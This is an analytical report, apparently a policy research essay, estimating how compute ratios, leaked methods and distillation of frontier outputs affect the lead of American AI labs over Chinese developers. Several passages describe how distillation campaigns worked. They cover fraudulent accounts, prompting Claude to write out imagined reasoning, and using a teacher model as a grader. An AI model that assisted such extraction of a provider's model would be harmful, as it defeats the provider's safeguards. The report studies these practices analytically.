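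Past catch-up speeds are an uncertain basis for converting a leaked advantage into months. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, tracked the least training compute anyone had used to reach each of a series of capability levels. Between 2023 and 2025, that minimum fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on how one averages the levels. For individual levels, the yearly reduction ranged from twofold to nearly 30,000-fold. In the discussion under the full post, a critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. Without them, the author still got 16-fold to 44-fold, and the critic conceded that point but continued to doubt the method. The author forecast a 20-fold reduction for the following year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

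These rates are unsuitable as g for a backward-looking gap because they describe how few resources others need to repeat an existing result, while g describes how fast the leader produces new ones. They also include the effects of distillation and copied methods, so using them to estimate what a leak is worth would mean relying on rates that earlier leaks had already raised.

### Tasks and scale

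Any single value of k averages over tasks that may differ widely. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examined smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its R1 model. The saving in pretraining compute was several-fold on the GPQA science questions and several orders of magnitude on MATH, a set of competition problems. With 5 and 100 as illustrative values of k, the formula at g = 15 gives seven months for science and twenty for mathematics from the same set of outputs.

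Part of the difference would disappear if each k were paired with a growth rate for the same task, because the leader's rate of progress also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on only three of the four measures it examined. Combining an efficiency gain from a mathematics test with a growth rate from a broad index gives a number of months that applies neither to mathematics nor to the capabilities the index covers.

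The same method can also help some followers more than others. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a design that activates only part of the network at a time makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. At g = 30, a follower that has enough compute for only the small run would gain ten days, while one that has enough for the large run would gain 4.9 months. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found in experiments that some known improvements helped small models, while others helped only as compute increased. A leader that measures k in its own largest runs will therefore tend to overestimate what a follower with fewer chips would gain.

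### Abilities that compute does not buy

The assumption that more compute can replace better methods fails when the old methods would not have produced an ability at any realistic scale. Reasoning models are the clearest case. Analysts often measure training efficiency by pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before post-training. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's in-house version of the capabilities index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than all three but scores 137, below o1 and o3.

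The difference came mostly from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Anyone who measured k by pretraining loss would have valued the secret behind o1 at almost nothing. A follower given a large saving in pretraining instead would have moved towards GPT-4.5 but still lacked the more valuable ability.

Loss is also an unreliable measure of g. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. Radar Digital reports that measures of capability did not speed up to match. Estimating g from the loss curve would make every leak appear to amount to almost no time when converted to months.

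A follower that knows the method still needs time to use it. Epoch AI argues that outputs alone rarely give a model reasoning ability across many kinds of task, and that followers probably still have to build practice environments and run the reinforcement learning themselves. They also need to train a new model, which takes three months in Epoch AI's example. The formula excludes all this time and gives the improvement in the follower's position once the new model exists. Until then, no test could detect an effect from the leak.

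### One-off gains and continuing flows

So far k has been a one-time gain. If a follower steals a method that doubles its efficiency and both sides then grow at the same rate, with g = 30, the lead shrinks by 2.4 months and stays that much shorter in the following years. But the benefit ends, or mostly ends, when the follower would have discovered the method itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others might stay valuable for years.

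A steady supply of leaked methods works differently, because each new one adds to those the follower already has. Suppose that a follower's effective compute grows 30-fold a year with leaks, the same as the leader's, and would grow 15-fold without them. Stopping the leaks would leave the follower behind by a factor of two after one year and four after two years. At the leader's growth rate, that preserves 2.4 months of lead after the first year and 4.9 after the second. For this kind of leak, the natural unit is months of lead preserved per year without leaks.

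Some channels that stay open don't produce a growing benefit. Suppose a follower trains each new model on the leader's latest outputs and so needs only a third of the compute it would otherwise use. Next year's outputs replace this year's instead of adding to them, so the saving stays threefold. The follower has to keep buying outputs just to stay 3.9 months closer to the leader than it would be without them, and when the leader stops selling, the follower loses those 3.9 months once. An analyst who compounded the threefold saving every year would instead calculate that ending sales sets the follower back 7.8 months after two years and 11.6 after three.

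## What compute and talent explain on their own

A follower with less compute should be some months behind even if it knows everything the leader knows. Comparing that lag with the measured gap gives a rough idea of how much leaks could affect the gap, without estimating the effect of each leak.

### Ten times the compute

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, over ten times as much as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) together. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion of that on research and training and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. MiniMax spent $180 million in nine months, and Zhipu spent $192 million in six.

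If the two Chinese companies kept spending at those rates all year, the ratio was about 11. For research and training alone, Anthropic spent about seven times as much as the two together and 11 times as much as Zhipu. The true ratios may be lower, because the Chinese companies' spending probably rose during the year. However, a dollar may buy less compute in China, because smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

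### Where China's chips come from

China uses far more AI computing power than it makes. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, compared the published plans of Nvidia and Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. Even if Huawei made twice as many chips as the highest public estimates, its output would equal only 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In McGuire's middle case, the share falls to 1% by 2027. Huawei's output grows in both cases, but Nvidia's grows faster.

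IFP estimates that the United States produces 50 to 100 times as much AI compute as China but has access to only about ten times as much. It lists four ways China narrows the gap: sales that Washington approves, smuggling, foreign factories that make chips for possible Chinese front companies, and rented time in foreign data centres.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count all of China's compute by converting each type of chip into the number of Nvidia H100s that could do as many operations per second.

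| Source of China's compute | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented in foreign data centres | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about an eighth to a seventh of the world's AI compute. A separate ChinaTalk analysis, based on the workload of Chinese models, also reached 2.8 million, although its author admits to a good deal of guesswork.

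Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for almost 300,000 of these. The rest of the estimate depends mainly on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%. Trade records also suggest a large hidden flow. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

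Smuggled and rented chips make up just over half of ChinaTalk's total. Under the conversion formula, losing all of them would put Chinese developers another 3.3 months behind at g = 15 and 2.6 months at g = 30. This illustrative calculation assumes that developers can use rented chips as effectively as chips in China. ChinaTalk doubts that offshore chips are suitable for large training runs, but Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia.

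### What a tenfold advantage is worth

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 blog post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, estimates that ten times as much compute is worth one to two years, or half to one model generation, but does not show a derivation. The formula gives less, 10.2 months at g = 15 and 8.1 months at g = 30.

The two answers may differ because they apply to different followers. With frontier training compute growing fivefold a year, a leader with ten times the follower's compute was at the follower's current level about 17 months ago, which is near the middle of Alexander's range. A follower whose methods were equally old would be 17 months behind, but one using today's methods on the same chips would do better than the leader did then, and at g = 15 it would be ten months behind. Alexander writes that most advances either spread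 quickly to the other country or are stolen by it, which fits the shorter figure better than his own.

The same post describes China's strategy as using smuggled chips and stolen technology to hold the gap to one or two years instead of four or five. The chips alone could not make that much difference. Alexander cites an IFP projection that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, and ten times as much with it. That reduction would shorten the gap by five months at g = 15, or by six to 12 months at Alexander's own rate for converting compute into time. Stolen technology would have to account for the remaining two years or so, and the post offers no evidence that its effect is that large.

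IFP attributes all of America's lead of about eight months to its tenfold advantage in compute. It expects an advantage of well over a hundredfold to add only "several months" to that lead, which is roughly what the formula predicts for another factor of ten.

### The residual

Epoch AI's average gap of seven months, measured with data through 2025, is about three months shorter than a tenfold compute gap predicts at g = 15. To express the difference as an efficiency gain, take the growth in the leader's effective compute over seven months, which is 15^(7/12), or about 4.9. The follower therefore performs as if it had 4.9 times less effective compute than the leader, when a count of its compute says ten times less. Dividing ten by 4.9 gives a net factor of about two:

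net factor = (uncounted chips × followers' own inventions × leaks) ÷ leader's efficiency advantage

Here, the leader's efficiency advantage is what it would have if nothing leaked and followers invented nothing themselves. A net factor of two is consistent with Epoch AI's judgement that followers can make up some of a tenfold disadvantage but probably not all of it.

The factor changes a good deal with the inputs. The table keeps the measured gap at seven months and varies the compute ratio and the growth rate. The compute ratio of 18 is Anthropic's total compute spending divided by Zhipu's, and the ratio of 5 is an invented value for a larger Chinese company.

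| Leader's compute ÷ follower's | Predicted lead, g = 15 | Net factor | Predicted lead, g = 30 | Net factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.1 months | 1.0 | 5.7 months | 0.7 |
| 10 | 10.2 months | 2.1 | 8.1 months | 1.4 |
| 18 | 12.8 months | 3.7 | 10.2 months | 2.5 |

A net factor below one means that the follower gets less out of its compute than the leader does. The factor depends just as much on the measured gap. Epoch AI's average covers gaps from four to 14 months. At g = 15 with a tenfold ratio, a four-month gap gives a net factor of 4.1, and a 14-month gap gives 0.4.

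Zhipu is the best case because both its spending and its gap are known. Anthropic spent 11 times as much as Zhipu on research and training compute, which predicts a lead of 10.7 months at g = 15 and 8.5 months at g = 30. CAISI put Zhipu's GLM-5.2 only six months behind the American frontier, which implies a net factor between two and three. The dates don't match well, since the spending is from 2025 and the model is from June 2026.

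### Larger companies and uncounted chips

MiniMax and Zhipu are small for Chinese technology companies. Alibaba's capital spending was $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Chan 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*), more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The two sums are not directly comparable, because capital spending buys equipment that lasts for years and part of Alibaba's serves cloud customers. Still, a tenfold gap between Anthropic and Alibaba looks unlikely.

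Chip counts support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 1.74 million H100 equivalents and Anthropic 1.19 million. If one Chinese company had a tenth of ChinaTalk's national total, Anthropic would have had only about four times as much compute. That ratio predicts a lead of 6.4 months at g = 15, so leaks would not be needed to explain the size of the lead unless the leader also has better methods. But ChinaTalk counts every AI chip that Chinese companies can use for any purpose, while Epoch AI counts only those the American labs use to develop and run their models, so the comparison overstates the Chinese company's relative compute.

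Start-ups can also use larger companies' chips. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips from the cloud business of Alibaba, one of its investors, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web. The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had also used Nvidia's newer GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3*. An analyst who missed either supply would overestimate the efficiency of Moonshot's methods. Alexander thinks this mistake explains most claims that Chinese models use compute more efficiently than American ones.

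Spending on compute also doesn't determine how much compute goes into a particular model. A follower could in principle match a leader that divides a larger supply among many experiments by putting nearly all its own chips into one training run, but the available figures don't show this happening. Epoch AI found that final training runs take a small share of research compute at MiniMax and Zhipu, as they do at OpenAI. It estimates that training took 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek's R1 and 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1, roughly the same tenfold ratio as in spending, though it calls the o1 figure a speculative guess.

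### Followers' talent and inventions

Some of the net factor may come from good research. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which cuts the memory needed to run a model by compressing the data it stores about the text it has processed. It also developed GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several attempts at a problem against one another, so training doesn't need a second network to judge them. According to Fortune (2026), Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said that being unable to simply add compute "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency". Fortune also reports that Meituan, a Chinese consumer internet company, says it trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (learned numbers) entirely on Chinese chips.

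The clearest evidence that people and methods matter may come from inside China. The Next Web reports that Kimi K3 outperforms Alibaba's own Qwen models, even though Alibaba supplied the chips. Access to compute alone evidently doesn't determine which Chinese developer leads.

Analysts disagree about which country has the better researchers. McGuire thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in both research talent and new algorithms. Epoch AI thinks the labs with the most compute probably also have the best people. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek, a ratio of about two to one after adjusting for prices. Higher pay should help the American labs recruit, but it is weak evidence that they have better researchers, because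 it also reflects how much money the labs have.

A follower's invention shortens the lead only if it helps the follower more than the leader. DeepSeek published both of its methods, so American labs could use them too. If each side became twice as efficient, a tenfold gap in effective compute would still be tenfold. Epoch AI points out that modern language models, reasoning models and the laws relating performance to scale came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute. A shortage of compute may encourage riskier ideas, but testing them at scale takes chips. Followers' inventions therefore contribute to the net factor, but probably not by much.

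### How a leader's better methods can hide leaks

The residual is a net figure, so leaks could be worth more than its size suggests. A prediction of ten months assumes that the follower's methods are as good as the leader's, but without leaks they might be worse. Anthropic argues that they would be, because more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. Anthropic is an interested party, but the mechanism is plausible.

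Comparing American labs suggests that one can have an advantage in methods. OpenAI used about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, which predicts that OpenAI would be 1.3 months ahead at g = 30. Yet in April 2026 Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, which probably outscored OpenAI's best public model. This is weak evidence, because release timing could explain a difference that small.

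The older a follower's methods would be without leaks, the more a leader's advantage in methods could hide. In the extreme case, they would be as old as the follower's compute, and the follower would be 17 months behind. A measured gap of seven months would then leave ten months for everything that helps the follower: leaks, published research, its own inventions and uncounted chips. If the follower would have had equally good methods anyway, the same gap leaves about three months at g = 15 and one month at g = 30. The top-down method therefore allows these influences a combined effect of one to ten months, and the share due to leaks is unknown.

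### Whether the compute gap is growing

In April 2026, Epoch AI quoted Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu, as saying that "the truth may be that the gap is actually widening". Zhipu has little reason to belittle the models it sells, but it is short of chips and so has some reason to complain. Epoch AI found that the gap in training compute between American and Chinese models had grown, but not dramatically, and guessed that the gap in total compute had stayed about the same. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released two months later, was slightly closer to the frontier than the earlier average.

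Keeping the compute ratio constant is getting harder. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. If a follower only doubled its compute each year, the ratio would double annually, and at g = 30 the lead would grow by 2.4 months a year.

American rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 could widen the gap faster. Suppliers now need a licence to send American chips to a foreign data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s, according to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026). An analyst cited in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of Chinese companies' AI compute. By the formula, losing all of that overseas compute would put the average Chinese developer only 1.3 to 1.6 months further behind. But IFP had expected the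 overseas supply to nearly triple during 2027, from one million H100 equivalents to 2.8 million, so the loss of future growth could matter more. Supplies within China are also uncertain, because Nvidia has stopped shipping its H200 chips there and Beijing has withheld approval for about 600,000 of them to enter from Hong Kong.

The effect on particular companies could be much larger than the average. Moonshot warned that losing overseas compute could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Going from six months to 12 would add three months to Moonshot's average gap even if each new model launched as close to the frontier as the last. Zhipu's next flagship model is already behind schedule. Cornelißen attributes the delays partly to American labs'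 defences against distillation, so the chip rules would not explain all of any widening of the gap in 2027.

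## How much followers gain by training on frontier outputs

Training on a frontier model's outputs probably makes a follower a few times as efficient. Epoch AI guesses that the gain is "several-fold". If that means two to four, the gain converts to about three to six months at g = 15, and two and a half to five months at g = 30. Most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than those at the frontier, so it doesn't settle a sharp dispute over how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. American officials think it is the main reason those models have narrowed the gap, while several people who study or build models think it is one reason among several.

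### How distillation works

A follower starts with a base model that it has pretrained or downloaded. DeepSeek pretrained the base model for R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A follower mostly uses frontier outputs after pretraining, when it teaches the base model to answer questions and carry out tasks.

The follower first collects answers from the stronger model, known as the teacher. A small example from November 2024 appears in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), for which Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told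 Reuters that the appeal is getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

Training on a frontier model's reasoning can improve a smaller model much more than training on final answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports that a small Llama model scored 3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after training on questions and final answers, and between 52% and 55% after training on reasoning text from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. On the harder MATH problems, the reasoning text raised the score only from 11% to between 12% and 16%, so part of the GSM8K gain may come from learning how to lay out a solution.

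Frontier labs usually hide a model's full reasoning from customers, so followers look for substitutes. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

The follower then filters the rival's answers it has collected. It can use the method that *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes for filtering answers from DeepSeek's own model. DeepSeek sampled several answers to each question, kept the correct ones and threw out reasoning that was hard to read, for example because it mixed languages. After adding some non-reasoning examples, it had about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total.

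Fine-tuning comes next, which means continuing to train the base model, now the student, on the selected text. For a question x and a teacher's answer made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, training adjusts the student's numbers to reduce this quantity:

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Each p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. As the loss falls, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written. Researchers first used "distillation" for a method in which the student also learns how likely the teacher was to write each of the other possible tokens. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3 at the Allen Institute for AI, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that APIs do not provide the information this requires. He thinks "synthetic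 data" describes today's practice better.

The follower can also use the teacher as a grader, sending it the student's answers with a marking scheme and using the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude this way. Lambert thinks it very unlikely that Claude was grading answers during a live training run, because DeepSeek's access was scattered.

In reinforcement learning, the student model has to make its own attempts. Another model's attempts contain different mistakes and different lucky guesses, so they are a poor guide to which of the student's own behaviors to strengthen. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts. Lambert notes that generating attempts accounts for most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and a follower cannot shift that work to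 a rival's API.

| Stage | What frontier outputs can supply | What the follower still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A small part of the text | Trillions of other tokens and the chips to train on them |
| Fine-tuning | Most of the worked examples | Filtering, and experiments to find out which examples help |
| Grading | Scores and comparisons | Answers from its own model |
| Reinforcement learning | Practice tasks | Millions of its own attempts and the software to run and check them |

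### The 16 million exchanges

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 16 million exchanges, nearly four fifths of them by MiniMax. Lambert estimated that each exchange was 10,000 to 25,000 tokens long, and the last column below is based on that estimate.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Tokens, on Lambert's assumption |
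|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, uncontroversial answers to politically sensitive questions | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | 130 to 325 billion |

Lambert puts the total for Moonshot and MiniMax at roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is 7.5 to 20 times Olmo 3's 20 billion tokens of fine-tuning data, and he thinks it could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. It is less than 3% of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain R1's base model.

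The average length of an exchange is a guess. If it was only 1,000 tokens, the three companies together collected about 16 billion tokens. That would still be nearly four times as much text as DeepSeek used to teach R1's reasoning to smaller models, so the companies probably had enough material for fine-tuning. DeepSeek collected 150,000 of the exchanges, and Lambert expects them to have had a negligible effect on its V4 model.

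The count covers only the activity that Anthropic detected on Claude. Chinese developers also used OpenAI's models, as the Reuters examples show, and nobody outside the companies knows the total. The number of tokens is also a crude measure of the benefit. Lambert says that researchers have often seen a teacher model's outputs make a student model worse, and that fitting those outputs into a training process is itself a research problem.

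MiniMax evidently valued the newest outputs most. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This suggests that followers have to renew the benefit with each generation of outputs and can't build it up over the years.

### What small models learned from R1

The clearest public experiment used a Chinese model as the teacher. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen models on the roughly 800,000 examples described above, without reinforcement learning afterwards. AIME is a mathematics competition, GPQA tests graduate-level science and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

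| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |

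The smallest student model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, but about half as high on LiveCodeBench and well below it on GPQA. Three quarters of the training examples were mathematics or code. Students this small can evidently learn a style of mathematical problem-solving without gaining the knowledge that GPQA's science questions require.

The comparison in the last row matters most for a follower. DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 26 points lower than the distilled version on AIME and seven points lower on GPQA. However, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite result for the same base model, using another team's reinforcement learning recipe and other mathematics tests. The advantage of distillation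 may therefore partly reflect how well each team did its reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI describes these students as having learned from R1's full probabilities, but Guo and colleagues describe ordinary fine-tuning on written examples. The difference matters because a customer can collect text, but not full probabilities, through an API. A customer would still be worse off than DeepSeek, which had R1's complete reasoning.

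The experiment is also weak evidence of how much the largest students gain. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so the 32-billion-parameter student takes nearly as much computation to run. R1 was also much stronger than the models trained on its outputs, whereas Moonshot and MiniMax already had capable models when they trained on Claude's outputs. A direct test would be to train the same large model twice, once with frontier outputs and once without.

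### The several-fold estimate

Epoch AI's guess also draws on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published its weights and all its data. According to Epoch AI, Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while training on a sixth as many tokens. Because distillation was only one part of the training process, Epoch AI treats this sixfold reduction in tokens as an upper bound on distillation's contribution.

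*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) makes a more modest claim, that its model narrowed the gap to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B with about a sixth of the tokens. In the reported results, the model scored lower than Qwen 3 on nine of 16 benchmarks, including by ten points on GPQA. Because it did slightly worse, using a sixth of the data does not make it six times as efficient, and some of the saving must come from better data cleaning.

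Counting the student's tokens also leaves out the compute that produced the teacher's answers. Lambert recalls that the Olmo team used millions of GPU-hours to generate synthetic data. The main training run took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, or 1.4 million GPU-hours. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the chips were not all the same kind, but generating the data clearly took a large share of the compute. A follower that buys answers through an API uses someone else's chips to generate them. Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute for anyone", which would be especially useful to a lab that has money but cannot buy enough chips.

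Epoch AI's other example is OpenAI's "mini" models, which it thinks are several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time in head-to-head comparisons. But the mini models often do noticeably worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge, and OpenAI, unlike outside followers, has full access to the larger models.

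In these examples, the savings are in tokens for Olmo 3 and in model size for the mini models. Epoch AI says it isn't clear how either translates into compute and calls its conclusion a weak guess, so the following conversion is illustrative.

| Gain in efficiency | g = 15 | g = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 months | 2.4 months |
| 4 | 6.1 months | 4.9 months |
| 6 (Olmo 3, as a ceiling) | 7.9 months | 6.3 months |

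A fourfold gain from distillation is compatible with the gaps that analysts have measured only if the leader also has better methods. At g = 15, a leader with ten times the follower's compute should be about ten months ahead. A fourfold gain would save the follower six months and cut that lead to four, but Epoch AI's average gap through 2025 was seven. A twofold advantage in methods would be enough to explain the difference of about three months. If distillation gave only a twofold gain, the lead would be about seven months without any advantage in methods.

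### Reasoning without borrowed examples

Sceptics' best evidence is R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained its V3 base model with reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning first, and rewarded only correct answers and the right format. The model's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Because the model improved this much by learning from its own attempts, DeepSeek seems to have had little need for reasoning from other labs' models.

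The base model had still been trained on some American outputs. Guo and colleagues say that they pretrained it on ordinary web pages and e-books without deliberately adding synthetic data, but they found that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI models. They think exposure to worked reasoning helped the model produce plausible attempts, which reinforcement learning could then select from.

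To check whether this exposure was necessary, they repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba released that model in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1, so its training data could not have included reasoning text from o1. After reinforcement learning it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba fine-tuned in the usual way and 9.3% for GPT-4o. So reinforcement learning can produce some reasoning ability without examples from an earlier reasoning model. However, 22% is far below 78%, and the model was too small to show whether a large one would have scored higher. Its training data could also have included answers from older American models.

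Olmo 3's training data is public, and Ettinger and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to their base model. They first removed practice questions that overlapped with its earlier training data, so that memorised answers would not distort the results. But they had deliberately included reasoning text late in pretraining, so their experiment is unsuitable for testing what happens without it.

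The OpenAI answers in R1-Zero's training data came from public web pages where other people had posted them. Cutting off Chinese customers from the API would not remove those pages. R1-Zero is therefore still good evidence that a follower with a strong base model can learn mathematical reasoning without collecting answers from an API, though it is weaker evidence that the follower would have done as well if American models had never existed.

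It also isn't much evidence about the skills that Moonshot and MiniMax were after. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem in an instant, but Guo and colleagues had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long. R1 solved only 49% of the tasks on one software engineering benchmark, against 42% for the ordinary V3 model. For writing, they could not find a reliable reward and used examples prepared by people. A teacher's examples should save a follower more time where it has no good way to score its own model's attempts. Lambert likewise says distillation can bring very large gains in areas where a lab has not yet built its own training process.

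### The main reason or one of several

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026) is the strongest official statement. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, and calls distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". Two months later, a US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Anthropic had been slightly more cautious in February, writing that the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models.

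The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is good evidence that the companies wanted the outputs, but it doesn't show how much better their models became. In their summary, the agencies say that distillation significantly shortens development, but not by how much.

The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after the original R1. Its outputs could have helped only later versions, not the original R1 that first alarmed American labs.

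The agencies say Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot announced K3 five weeks after Fable 5's public release. That is enough time to collect answers and fine-tune on them, but not to pretrain a large model before that, so Fable's outputs can only have affected the last stages of training. If they had transferred all of Fable's abilities, K3 would have been about five weeks behind the public frontier, but scaling01's preliminary estimate put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The data may still have helped K3 a good deal, since nobody knows how far behind it would have been without them.

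Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese labs' post-training, and especially that anyone could easily measure its effect as a time gap. Toner told the Senate that several other factors are at least as important, including innovation by Chinese researchers and other forms of theft. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Wildeford and Bearman want the US government to sanction the companies involved, but they too call the size of the transfer "unclear and disputed" in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*.

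Lambert, like Anthropic, has some stake in the matter. He builds open models and has relied on synthetic data, so a broad crackdown could affect his work. His argument about reinforcement learning is easier to check than the agencies' claim, because Chinese labs have published their methods. But it shows only that distillation is not enough on its own, and Anthropic and the agencies could accept that while still believing that distillation matters a great deal.

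The two sides may disagree more about what to compare the effect with than about its size. At g = 15 and with a tenfold gap in compute, everything that helps followers could be worth up to ten months, if their methods would otherwise have lagged as far behind as their compute. A fourfold gain from distillation would account for six of those months, and the official could fairly call it the main reason. A twofold gain would account for three, making it one factor among several. The available evidence cannot distinguish a twofold gain from a fourfold one.

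### What followers could use instead

A leader that withheld its outputs would preserve at most what followers gain from training on them, because followers could find other sources of data. The newsletter Interconnected, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026, describes distillation as a quick fix for a shortage of good data. American labs buy training examples from companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which pay professionals to write and check them. China has no comparable industry, and researchers at one Chinese lab said they had tried local suppliers and found the quality poor.

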